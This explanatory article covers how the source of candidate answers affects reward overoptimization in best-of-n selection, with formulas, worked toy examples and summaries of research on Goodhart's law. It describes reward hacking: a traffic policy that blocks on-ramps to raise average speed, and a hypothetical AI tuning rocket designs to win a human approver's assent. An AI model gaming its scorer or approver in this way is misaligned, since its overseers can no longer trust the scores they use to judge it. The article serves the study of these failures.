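# How the source of candidate answers affects measured overoptimization

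## The question and the quantities involved

Many automated systems choose among possible outputs using a score that only approximates what people want. A chatbot developer may generate several answers to a question and show the one that a scoring model rates highest. A chemist may search for molecules with a high predicted binding strength. Overoptimization occurs when optimizing harder for such a score raises the score but lowers the quality it is meant to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

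Researchers usually plot this loss of quality against how hard a system has optimized the score. The loss may also depend on where the candidates came from, because a score that works well on one population of outputs can work badly on another.

### One scorer, three language models

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a small scale. The experiment used three small language models: Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Each model wrote 512 answers to each of 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. A reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, scored every answer. The researchers kept the top-scoring answer from some number of candidates and checked whether its final result was correct.

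The winner's score rose steadily with the number of candidates, but accuracy did not. With 256 candidates per question, Gemma's accuracy was 4.23 percentage points higher than with a single random answer. Llama's was 0.51 points lower and Qwen's 1.50 points lower. Gemma's gain was larger, at least 4.84 points, with some smaller number of candidates.

The true reward is the quality one wants, or a trusted measurement that stands in for it. In this experiment, it is correctness. The proxy reward is the imperfect score that the system actually optimizes, which here comes from the reward model. Trusted measurements can be expensive, so some experiments use a substitute for them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. The large model is called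 a gold reward model, and researchers can use it to measure "quality" for thousands of outputs without asking a person.

The proxy-true gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward for the selected outputs. The gap is meaningful only if both rewards are on the same scale, and raw reward-model scores have no natural unit. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every reward model so that the unoptimized language model averaged zero, and rescaled the proxies against held-out labels. For the maths problems, Schweisthal and colleagues used separate questions to fit a curve that converts a score into a predicted probability of being correct. Subtracting actual accuracy from that prediction gives the gap in percentage points.

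| Model that wrote the answers | Change in accuracy, best of 256 against one answer | Predicted minus actual accuracy, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 points | 9.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 points | 1.8 points |

Gemma has by far the largest gap and is the only model that selection helped. (The two columns come from different sets of questions. Averaged over all the pairings of model and scorer in the experiment, the prediction error changed little with the number of candidates, so the last column gives the size of the gap and says nothing about its growth.)

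The gap between the proxy and the true reward can grow without the true reward falling. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. In the paper's simplest weak case, the true reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Past a certain threshold, stricter selection keeps raising the proxy while the average true reward stays constant, so the gap grows without limit.

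Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a milder case, in which the true reward and the error are both normally distributed and the true reward varies more than the error. The true reward then also rises without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected candidates shrinks to zero. If the two are independent and the true reward has twice the variance of the error, each extra unit of proxy raises the true reward by about two thirds of a unit and widens the gap by about a third. In their strong case, the error is heavy-tailed (its extreme values are not exponentially rare) and the largest errors fall on the worst candidates, so selection drives the true reward down to its minimum. The gap can widen in any of these cases, so measuring the gap alone doesn't distinguish them.

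### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The maths experiment selects answers by best-of-n, which means drawing n candidates from a generator and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. This needs no retraining, but it can compete with methods that do. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI reported results for WebGPT, a language model that browsed the web to answer questions. Best-of-64 outperformed a version of WebGPT that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning.

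Researchers measure how much optimization a given n represents by the KL divergence between the distribution of selected outputs, q, and the generator's original distribution, p. This is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A KL divergence of zero means that selection has not changed the distribution. If selection keeps only candidates from a subset that the generator produces 1% of the time, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

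Best-of-n costs slightly less than picking from the top 1/n of the distribution, because the winner sometimes falls outside that top slice. Its cost follows from ranks alone. Give each candidate a number u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the generator's output that scores below it. For a single random draw, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), since all n draws must fall below a given level for the maximum to do so. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the result is

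KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.62 nats for n = 100 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats, so drawing more samples soon becomes impractical. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Matching that by sampling would take about 60,000 candidates per prompt.

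The formula has no term for the generator or the scorer. Two models that each produce 256 answers therefore have the same nominal value, 4.55 nats, whatever kinds of answers they write.

The formula is exact only when no two candidates tie in score, and repeated outputs count as ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, and the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

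They also show that if no output has probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 100 and outputs no likelier than one in a million, that is at most 0.02 nats. For n = 60,000, the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if every output is rarer than about one in seventy billion. Long, varied text may meet that condition, but a model that keeps giving the same short answer will not, and its true KL divergence is lower than the plotted value. Two generators at the same position on the horizontal axis of a best-of-n plot can therefore have different KL divergences.

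### One pool of samples for every n

The simplest way to measure a best-of-n curve is to draw n candidates, record the true reward of the one with the highest proxy reward, and repeat. This is wasteful because each data point uses n samples and each value of n needs new ones. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a more efficient method in an appendix. The method draws one pool of N candidates, ranks them by proxy reward from worst to best, and averages over every possible subset of size n. The candidate at rank i wins the subsets in which the other n−1 members all rank below it, so its share of wins is C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true rewards with these shares as weights gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-n performance.

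In a pool of four candidates, each has weight 1/4 when n = 1. When n = 2, there are six pairs, and the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. When n = 4, the top candidate has all the weight. The whole curve is computed from the same four true rewards, so experiments can report many values of n with little extra computation.

The estimate is less reliable at large n, where it rests on very few candidates per prompt. Data are even scarcer when the true reward is known for only one answer per prompt, the setting for which Schweisthal and colleagues designed their version of the estimator. Their effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at n = 1 to about 25 at n = 256. Neighbouring points on the curve also share data, so a smooth curve is weaker confirmation than the same number of independent measurements.

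The estimator also inherits any weakness in its measure of true reward. *WebGPT* scored the selected answers with a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data. This model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. The paper expected it to overestimate true reward for sufficiently large n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too.

### Where candidates come from

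A candidate generator is the distribution or procedure that produces the outputs to be scored. Uniform sampling gives every point in a space the same chance of being chosen, so over strings of letters it produces almost only gibberish. A base policy is a trained model before any optimization against the proxy, and its samples cluster in the small part of the space that resembles its training data. Gradient search starts from a candidate and moves it step by step in the direction that raises the proxy reward. This requires a space where candidates can be changed in small steps, such as the pixels of an image or a numerical encoding of a molecule.

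The source of candidates matters because a proxy's accuracy depends on which candidates it scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the correlation between a measure and a goal is defined only for a given probability distribution over candidates, which may be a complicated one, such as the distribution of neural networks after 100,000 steps of training. The same holds for a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, and this depends on the generator that produces them.

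Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail under optimization. The generator affects them differently. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were in ordinary cases. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the two, as when a teacher alters the marks on a test and pupils learn nothing more. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

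Gao and colleagues applied this scheme to reward models. They showed that when the noise is independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward rises by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy reward. Regressional Goodhart of this kind can therefore widen the gap between proxy and true reward, but it cannot make the true reward fall. They did observe falls, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. They give the example of a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

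The generator can affect both mechanisms. The variances in the formula are calculated over the candidates it produces. If the noise variance is 1 and the candidates differ widely in quality, with variance 4, then 80% of each increase in proxy is real improvement. That share falls to 20% if the candidates are all about equally good, with variance 0.25. In extremal Goodhart, selection can reach a region where the proxy is misleading only if the generator produces candidates there or a search procedure moves into it.

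### Is sampling a fair model of search?

The four-part scheme expands an earlier discussion by Scott Garrabrant, who raised the matter as a puzzle about gradient descent. Garrabrant was used to picturing optimization as sampling many points and taking the one with the highest score. In that picture, "n bits of optimization" means choosing the best of 2^n points, so ten bits means 1,024 candidates, or about 5.9 nats by the formula above. Garrabrant doubted that this was a good picture of most real optimization.

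Suppose an AI system designs rockets and a person approves or rejects them. Human approval might remain a decent guide even if the system samples an enormous number of designs until one is approved. It might be a poor guide if the system instead tunes a design step by step against an accurate model of the approver, because local search could find ways to gain approval that have little to do with whether the rocket flies. Garrabrant saw adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that fool a classifier, as a sign that this concern was real.

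Garrabrant also proposed comparing the true rewards of points found by random sampling with those of points found by sampling followed by local search on the proxy. The comparison includes only points whose proxy rewards lie in the same narrow, high band, so any difference in true reward cannot be due to one method having reached higher proxy scores. Other researchers soon ran a version of this test on small neural networks.

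David Manheim replied in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* that the problem is the idea of a state space. The sampling picture resembles the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 definition, which measures optimization power by how far up a ranking of all possible states a process gets. Gradient descent evaluates a point, computes a local direction of improvement, moves, and repeats. It never ranks 2^n states and may ignore most of the space. It can find a point that a grid search would reach only at an enormous resolution, but it can also search one neighbourhood in great detail and miss a far better region that a coarser method finds. Manheim considered the coarser method clearly the more powerful optimizer in such a case, but did not know how to express that as a number.

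On this view, a long search is not by itself evidence of overoptimization, since the method may just be inefficient or the problem hard. Manheim thought extreme values of the proxy or the inputs were better warning signs. A commenter objected that entropy still works as a measure, because training narrows a broad distribution over network weights and one can measure by how much. Manheim answered that the entropy of a distribution of outputs is not comparable with an entropy over ranked states, so entropy does not allow a straightforward comparison between types of optimization. KL divergence has a related problem. If gradient search in a continuous space always ends at the same few points, its KL divergence from the starting distribution is infinite, however small the improvement in score.

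### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that, for a given scorer and task, the gap between proxy and true reward depends only on optimization strength. If so, curves from different generators should coincide when plotted against the same measure of strength, and candidates with equal proxy rewards should have equal true rewards on average, whichever generator produced them. Smooth scaling curves, such as OpenAI's curves relating gold reward to KL divergence, make this simplification attractive. The other hypothesis is that the gap also depends on the generator, so the curves differ even at equal strength.

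How optimization strength is measured can create or hide a difference between generators. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization algorithms, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Evidence that generators differ is therefore stronger if the difference also appears in Garrabrant's comparison at matched proxy reward.

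The maths experiment is evidence against the crudest form of the strength-only hypothesis. Changing the model that wrote the answers, while keeping the scorer, the questions and n fixed, moved the effect of selection from a gain of 4.23 points to a loss of 1.50. But the three models also differ in how often they are right before selection, and selection has less room to improve a strong model's results. When Schweisthal and colleagues swapped in a reward model that tracked correctness better, all three models gained, by 23.71 points for Gemma, 15.92 for Llama and 3.11 for Qwen. The models ranked in the same order as before, as expected if room for improvement accounts for much of the difference.

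## Theory of how the generator sets the best-of-n curve

When no candidates tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n. The true reward of best-of-n also depends on how good the highly ranked candidates are, which is determined by the generator and the scorer together.

Let m(u) be the mean true reward of candidates at proxy quantile u, the rank between 0 and 1 used to derive the KL formula. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), as before. Selection uses nothing about a candidate except its score, so winners at quantile u are on average exactly as good as other candidates at u. The mean true reward of best-of-n, written V(n), is therefore

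V(n) = ∫₀¹ m(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) calls this the best-of-n quantile identity. The number of draws, n, appears only in the weights. With n = 1 every quantile counts equally, and with n = 100 the top 1% of the ranking carries 63% of the weight. Any strictly increasing change to the proxy's scale preserves the ranking, so V(n) stays the same.

Integrating by parts gives the value of one more candidate:

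V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n·(1−u)·m′(u) du.

The weight u^n·(1−u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the effect of adding a 100th candidate depends mostly on whether true reward is still rising around the 99th percentile. Scoring errors confined to the top 0.1% of the ranking make little difference until n reaches the hundreds.

The function m(u) combines the score at quantile u with the mean true reward of candidates with that score. A generator can change either one. It may produce worse answers than another generator at the same score, or it may differ only in how often it produces high scores.

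### One scorer, two generators

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A generator has five possible outputs, and the scorer, proxy A, overrates the two rarest. The last column below adds a second generator that produces those two outputs a tenth as often and produces output c more often to make up the difference.

| Output | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability, Wahi's generator | Probability, second generator |
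|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| d | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.035 | 0.0035 |
| e | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Best-of-n returns a given output when it is among the n draws and none scores higher. If F is the probability of drawing that output or a lower-scoring one, and F′ the probability of drawing a lower-scoring one, this happens with probability F^n − F′^n. For output c under Wahi's generator with n = 8, that is 0.96^8 − 0.80^8, or 0.55. The curves plot the expected true reward at each n, which is the sum of each output's true reward times its probability of being returned.

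| n | True reward, Wahi's generator | True reward, second generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 17 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

With Wahi's generator, true reward peaks at n = 8 and then falls towards 0.10, the true reward of output e. With the second generator, it peaks at n = 17, at a higher level, and takes about ten times as many draws to fall as far. The scorer is the same in both columns, and the two generators have almost the same average quality before selection. On a plot against n, one system would still appear to overoptimize much sooner than the other.

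Garrabrant's comparison at matched proxy reward would show no difference between generators here. Each output has one score and one true reward, so two candidates with equal scores are equally good whichever generator produced them. The generators differ only in how often they produce each score.

Matching only the *average* proxy reward of the selected outputs is a weaker control, and under it the two generators differ in true reward. With n = 8, Wahi's generator reaches an average proxy reward of 0.776 and a true reward of 0.68. With n = 11, the second generator reaches nearly the same average proxy reward, 0.775, but a true reward of 0.84. Outputs d and e make up 28% of the selected outputs for Wahi's generator and 4% for the second. A plot of average true reward against average proxy reward can therefore differ between two generators even when the scorer is equally accurate on both at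 every score.

### Which shapes the curve can take

The quantile identity implies that moving from one candidate to two changes true reward by ∫ m(u)·(2u−1) du, which is twice the covariance between true reward and proxy quantile. The curve therefore rises at first exactly when the generator's higher-ranked outputs tend to have higher true reward. As n grows, V(n) approaches the true reward of the generator's top-ranked outputs. This limit can be below V(1) even if the curve rises at first, or above V(1) even if it falls at first.

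Wahi's second scorer, proxy B, gives its highest score, 0.90, to output *a*, which is common but worthless, and scores everything else roughly correctly. True reward under Wahi's generator therefore drops immediately, from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, classify the possible curves into four shapes:

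- monotonic improvement, in which true reward only rises
- reward hacking, in which it rises and then falls
- "reward grokking", in which it falls and then rises
- immediate decline, in which it only falls

Their theorem is too broad in stating that these are the only shapes best-of-n can produce with any bounded true reward. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Then V(n) = 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 0.9999^n − 0.99^n, which rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, rises to 0.95 near n = 463 and then falls toward zero. The proof applies a classical result about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that changes with n.

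The classification does hold if m(u) is monotone or has a single turning point. With the weights n·u^(n−1), V(n) cannot cross any level more often than m(u) does. If m(u) rises once and falls once, it crosses each level at most twice, so V(n) can have only one peak. In the counterexample, m(u) and V(n) both cross the level 0.5 four times.

Khalaf and colleagues also predict the curve's shape from the slope of m(u) at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines what happens for large n, but the slope at the bottom does not determine how the curve starts, because every quantile counts equally at n = 1. For example, if m(u) = 0.5 + u − 1.2u², true reward rises at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, which their rule classifies as reward hacking. But V(n) declines from the start, from 0.60 at n = 1 to 0.57 at n = 2 and 0.53 at n = 3.

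These corrections matter because their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the n at which the slope of V(n) is zero and assumes there is only one. If the curve has two peaks, the method could return the lower one. Such a curve may also arise without a contrived ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed a case in which the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is log-normal (its logarithm is normally distributed). As selection became stricter, true reward rose, fell and rose again to a higher level than before. They could not prove this, and they warn that the numerical computation may be unreliable.

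### Normally distributed rewards and errors

The curve has a simple form when the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error and both are normally distributed. True reward then rises in the fixed proportion to proxy reward that Gao and colleagues derived. In terms of quantiles, m(u) is a straight line when plotted against the standard normal value at quantile u, and the identity becomes

V(n) = average true reward + M(n) · Var(true)/√(Var(true) + Var(error)),

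where M(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. M(n) is 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.85 for n = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in sampling raises the gain by about half. It never exceeds √(2 log n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n, where the candidates' covariance sets the factor that multiplies M(n).

If the error variance is again 1, best-of-100 gains 4.5 units when the candidates' true rewards have variance 4, and 0.56 units, an eighth as much, when they have variance 0.25.

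When n is large, the best-of-n score depends on the extremes of the score distribution, where the normal model is least reliable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that a gold reward model's scores for 8,192 responses per prompt departed systematically from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how heavy-tailed reward model errors affect training with a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. Developers use this penalty to keep the trained model in the region where the reward model is accurate.

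Their first theorem shows that the KL penalty can fail completely. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. These policies move a little probability onto outputs with extremely high scores. Suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds x with probability x^−3, for x above 1. A new policy gives 1% probability to outputs scoring above 1,000, which the base policy produces once in a billion draws. This adds about 15 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the probability to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

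When the proxy reward has a light tail, giving even a small probability to very high scores requires a large KL divergence from the base policy. For example, if the proxy reward exceeds x with probability e^−x, giving 1% probability to scores above 1,000 raises the average by about 10 but requires a KL divergence of nearly 10 nats. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward has a light tail, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average reward. If the true reward is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore gain unlimited proxy reward while its true reward ends up no better than the base policy's.

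Best-of-n does not deliberately build such policies, but it resembles another model in the paper, which keeps only candidates whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, a very high proxy reward almost always comes from a very large error, so the top-ranked candidates are only average in quality. True reward may rise at first, but it eventually returns to the generator's average.

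El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same return to average when true reward is uniform on [0, 1] and the error follows a power law. Over part of the range, proxy and true reward become negatively correlated among the selected candidates. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A worse candidate needs a bigger error to be selected, so it tends to overshoot by more and end up with a higher proxy score than a better one.

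They draw a pessimistic rule of thumb from this case. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward before selection, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(ρ^−2 − 1) can be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.99 that fraction is 14%, roughly as selective as best-of-7. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The results differ in whether they assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

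| Result | Condition on the tails | Independence assumed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, theorems 1 and 3 | Proxy reward heavy-tailed | No | Some policies have unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL divergence |
| Kwa and colleagues, theorem 4 | Error and true reward light-tailed, true reward unbounded | Yes | True reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks |
| Kwa and colleagues, theorem 5 | Error heavy-tailed, true reward much lighter-tailed | Yes | Rising threshold returns true reward to its average |
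| Kwa and colleagues, theorem 6 | Error's tail lighter than any exponential, true reward unbounded | Yes | Rising threshold raises true reward without limit |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, theorem 5 | Error and true reward both follow power laws | Yes | Correlation among the selected tends to 1 if the error has the thinner tail, and turns negative if its tail is thicker |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang, theorem 6 | Error's tail is thickest for the worst candidates | No | True reward falls without limit |

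The last row shows how much it matters that the error is independent of true reward. There, the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of true reward, and only the thickness of its tail varies. Selection favors the candidates whose error has the thickest tail, which are the ones with the lowest true reward.

The reassuring results about light tails can also fail when the error depends on true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact except for candidates with true reward between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates. They give the limiting true reward as 0, but it is 1, because candidates at the top of the noisy band need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold.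 With either value, true reward stops rising, whereas an independent error with the same light tail would let it grow without limit.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, which would rule out overoptimization if errors were independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They also say a better search might find heavier tails, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the public ones did not.

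In all these theorems, "heavy-tailed" describes the scorer's error on a given generator's answers. Suppose a scorer overrates each answer by e^L points, where L is the answer's length in hundreds of words. One model's answer lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 25 words, so the error on its answers exceeds x with probability x^−4, a heavy-tailed power law. Another model never writes more than 200 words, so the same scorer's error on its answers is bounded and never exceeds 7.4 points. Any system with a finite set of outputs has a bounded error, so in practice "heavy-tailed" means that a heavy-tailed distribution fits the scores well over the range they cover.

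### Why distance from the base policy is not enough

The heavy-tail theorems show that the gap between proxy and true reward can be large even when the KL divergence is small. Wahi uses an example with three equally likely outputs to show that the gap can also be small when the divergence is large. All three outputs have a true reward of 0, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1, so the base policy has a gap of 1/3. Wahi compares two policy classes, each containing the base policy and one alternative.

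| Alternative to the base policy | KL divergence from the base policy | Gap of the alternative | Largest gap in its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.280 nats | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) | 0.013 nats | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first alternative is about twenty times as far from the base policy as the second, but it moves away from the overrated output, while the second moves slightly towards it.

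Wahi notes that when the scorer's errors all lie in an interval of width W, KL divergence limits the change in the gap to W·√(KL/2). In the three-output example, W is 1, so the limit is 0.08 for the nearer policy, whose gap grew by 0.07, and 0.37 for the farther one, whose gap shrank by 0.18. Both changes are within the bound, but the bound doesn't show whether the gap will grow or shrink.

Restricting which distributions an optimizer can reach is no more reliable. In the five-output example, Wahi also tried a one-parameter family of distributions that shifts probability a limited amount along a fixed direction. This family finished with a true reward of 0.60 against proxy A, where it never concentrated on output e, but 0.04 against proxy B, whose error is on the common output.

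### Correlation under the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to the generator, or base policy. They call a scoring function a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation condition places almost no restriction on how far the proxy and true reward can differ on outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

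One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. Under ordinary human driving, the two rise together. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left cars stuck on the ramps. Its true reward was −57.4 thousand, compared with −2.3 thousand for the base policy.

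A high correlation between proxy and true reward under the generator gives little protection against strong selection. For Wahi's generator and proxy A, the correlation is 0.93, yet the policy that maximizes the proxy always returns output e, which has a true reward of 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the base policy. For the second generator, the correlation is 0.99 and the policy that maximizes the proxy still always returns e. El-Mhamdi and Hoang report a similar result from a toy recommender system whose proxy underestimated how addictive the content was. They drew 100,000 settings from a log-normal distribution, and the correlation between proxy and true reward across these settings was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy reward had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward available was 56,539.

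Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is harder to meet than the usual definition of overoptimization, because true reward must fall below the base policy's average, not just decline from its peak. With 64 draws from Wahi's generator, true reward is well past its peak but still above that average, so this would not count as reward hacking. It falls below the average starting at n = 87.

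Their main theorem gives a lower bound on true reward. Measure the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy in standard deviations, also taken under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1−r²)·χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of q/p over the optimized policy's outputs, minus 1, where q and p are the probabilities that the optimized and base policies give an output. KL divergence averages log(q/p) instead, so chi-squared penalizes outputs that were very rare under the base policy far more heavily. The optimized policy must also never produce an output that has zero probability under the base policy.

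The bound is informative in the five-output example. For best-of-8 with Wahi's generator, χ² is 2.95, and the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.30, compared with an actual rise of 0.37. The guaranteed gain shrinks as n grows and disappears after about n = 67, somewhat before true reward falls below the base policy's average.

For best-of-n without ties, χ² equals n²/(2n−1) − 1, or roughly n/2, so the penalty in the bound grows like √n. When proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-n raises the proxy score by only about √(2 log n) standard deviations. Unless the correlation is perfect, the bound therefore stops giving a useful guarantee once n is large enough.

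Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that penalizes chi-squared divergence. In tasks with many steps, they measure the divergence between two policies' distributions of situations and actions, because small changes in behaviour can accumulate into very different situations. In the traffic simulator, the method raised true reward to −1.15 thousand, about twice as good as the base policy. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only if training can make the right-hand side of the bound positive, which they show is not possible in general.

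### Capping how far up the ranking selection goes

As n grows, best-of-n concentrates on a smaller and smaller top fraction of the generator's ranked outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses a variant that keeps this fraction fixed. It draws N candidates and returns one at random from the best N/M, rounded up. As N grows, the output approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the generator's ranked outputs. In the quantile identity, this replaces the weights n·u^(n−1) with a constant weight M above the quantile 1 − 1/M and zero below it.

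With Wahi's generator and M = 5, true reward tends to 0.79 as N increases. That is higher than ordinary best-of-n achieves at any n, and it doesn't decay with further sampling. The limit falls to 0.47 with M = 20 and to 0.10 with M = 200.

Their guarantee compares the method with any chosen target policy that produces only outputs the base policy can also produce. Up to a constant factor, it falls short of the target by at most

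coverage shortfall + M·ε + 1/N.

The coverage shortfall is the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. It is zero if no output is more than M times as likely under the target policy as under the base policy. The quantity ε measures how often the scorer and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers from the base policy is better. Raising M makes more targets reachable but gives the scorer's errors more influence. Ordinary best-of-n has a similar bound, apart from logarithmic factors, with n in place of M, so its error term grows with every extra draw. Sriraman and Block show that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n is about as good as any method that only samples from the base policy and scores the results.

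The guarantee assumes independent draws and bounded rewards, and someone has to choose M without knowing the true reward. It is also specific to a generator, because ε is an average over the base policy's answers. Proxy A misorders 3.7% of random pairs from Wahi's generator and 0.4% of pairs from the second one, although it gives any particular output the same score whichever generator produced it.

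The guarantee concerns win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a random answer from the base policy, with ties counting half. Sriraman and Block prefer this measure because people usually judge language models by comparing pairs of answers. They prove that a small ε does not ensure a good average true reward. In the five-output example, a system that always returns output e has a third of the base policy's average true reward, but its win rate is 50.25% because half of the base policy's answers are the worthless output a.

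## Dimension and the geometry of the search space

The formulas for best-of-n contain no term for the number of dimensions. KL divergence depends only on n, and the quantile identity depends only on n and how true reward varies along the proxy's ranking. Yet high dimension is a common explanation for why optimizers find a scorer's mistakes, since the scorer can be wrong in more directions. A small model shows when that explanation holds.

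### A linear scorer in many dimensions

In this example, d numbers, x₁ to x_d, describe each candidate, and the generator draws each number independently from a standard normal distribution. The true reward is x₁. The proxy reward is x₁ + 0.1·(x₂ + … + x_d), so the scorer wrongly gives slight credit for every other coordinate. This is the normal model of the previous section with an error variance of 0.01·(d−1). Best-of-100 therefore raises the true reward by 2.51/√(1 + 0.01(d−1)) and the proxy reward by 2.51·√(1 + 0.01(d−1)).

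| Dimensions | Error variance | Gain in true reward | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.50 | 2.52 |
| 101 | 1 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 1,001 | 10 | 0.76 | 8.32 |

The KL divergence is 3.62 nats in every row. (These figures, and the others calculated from this model below, are illustrations and not measurements of a real system.)

Dimension affects the results in the table only because each new coordinate adds error. If the weight on each extra coordinate instead shrinks as coordinates are added, the error variance can be held at 1. With 1,000 extra coordinates, for example, each weight would be 0.032. Best-of-100 then gains 1.77 in true reward and 3.55 in proxy reward, whether there are 101 dimensions, 1,001 or a million.

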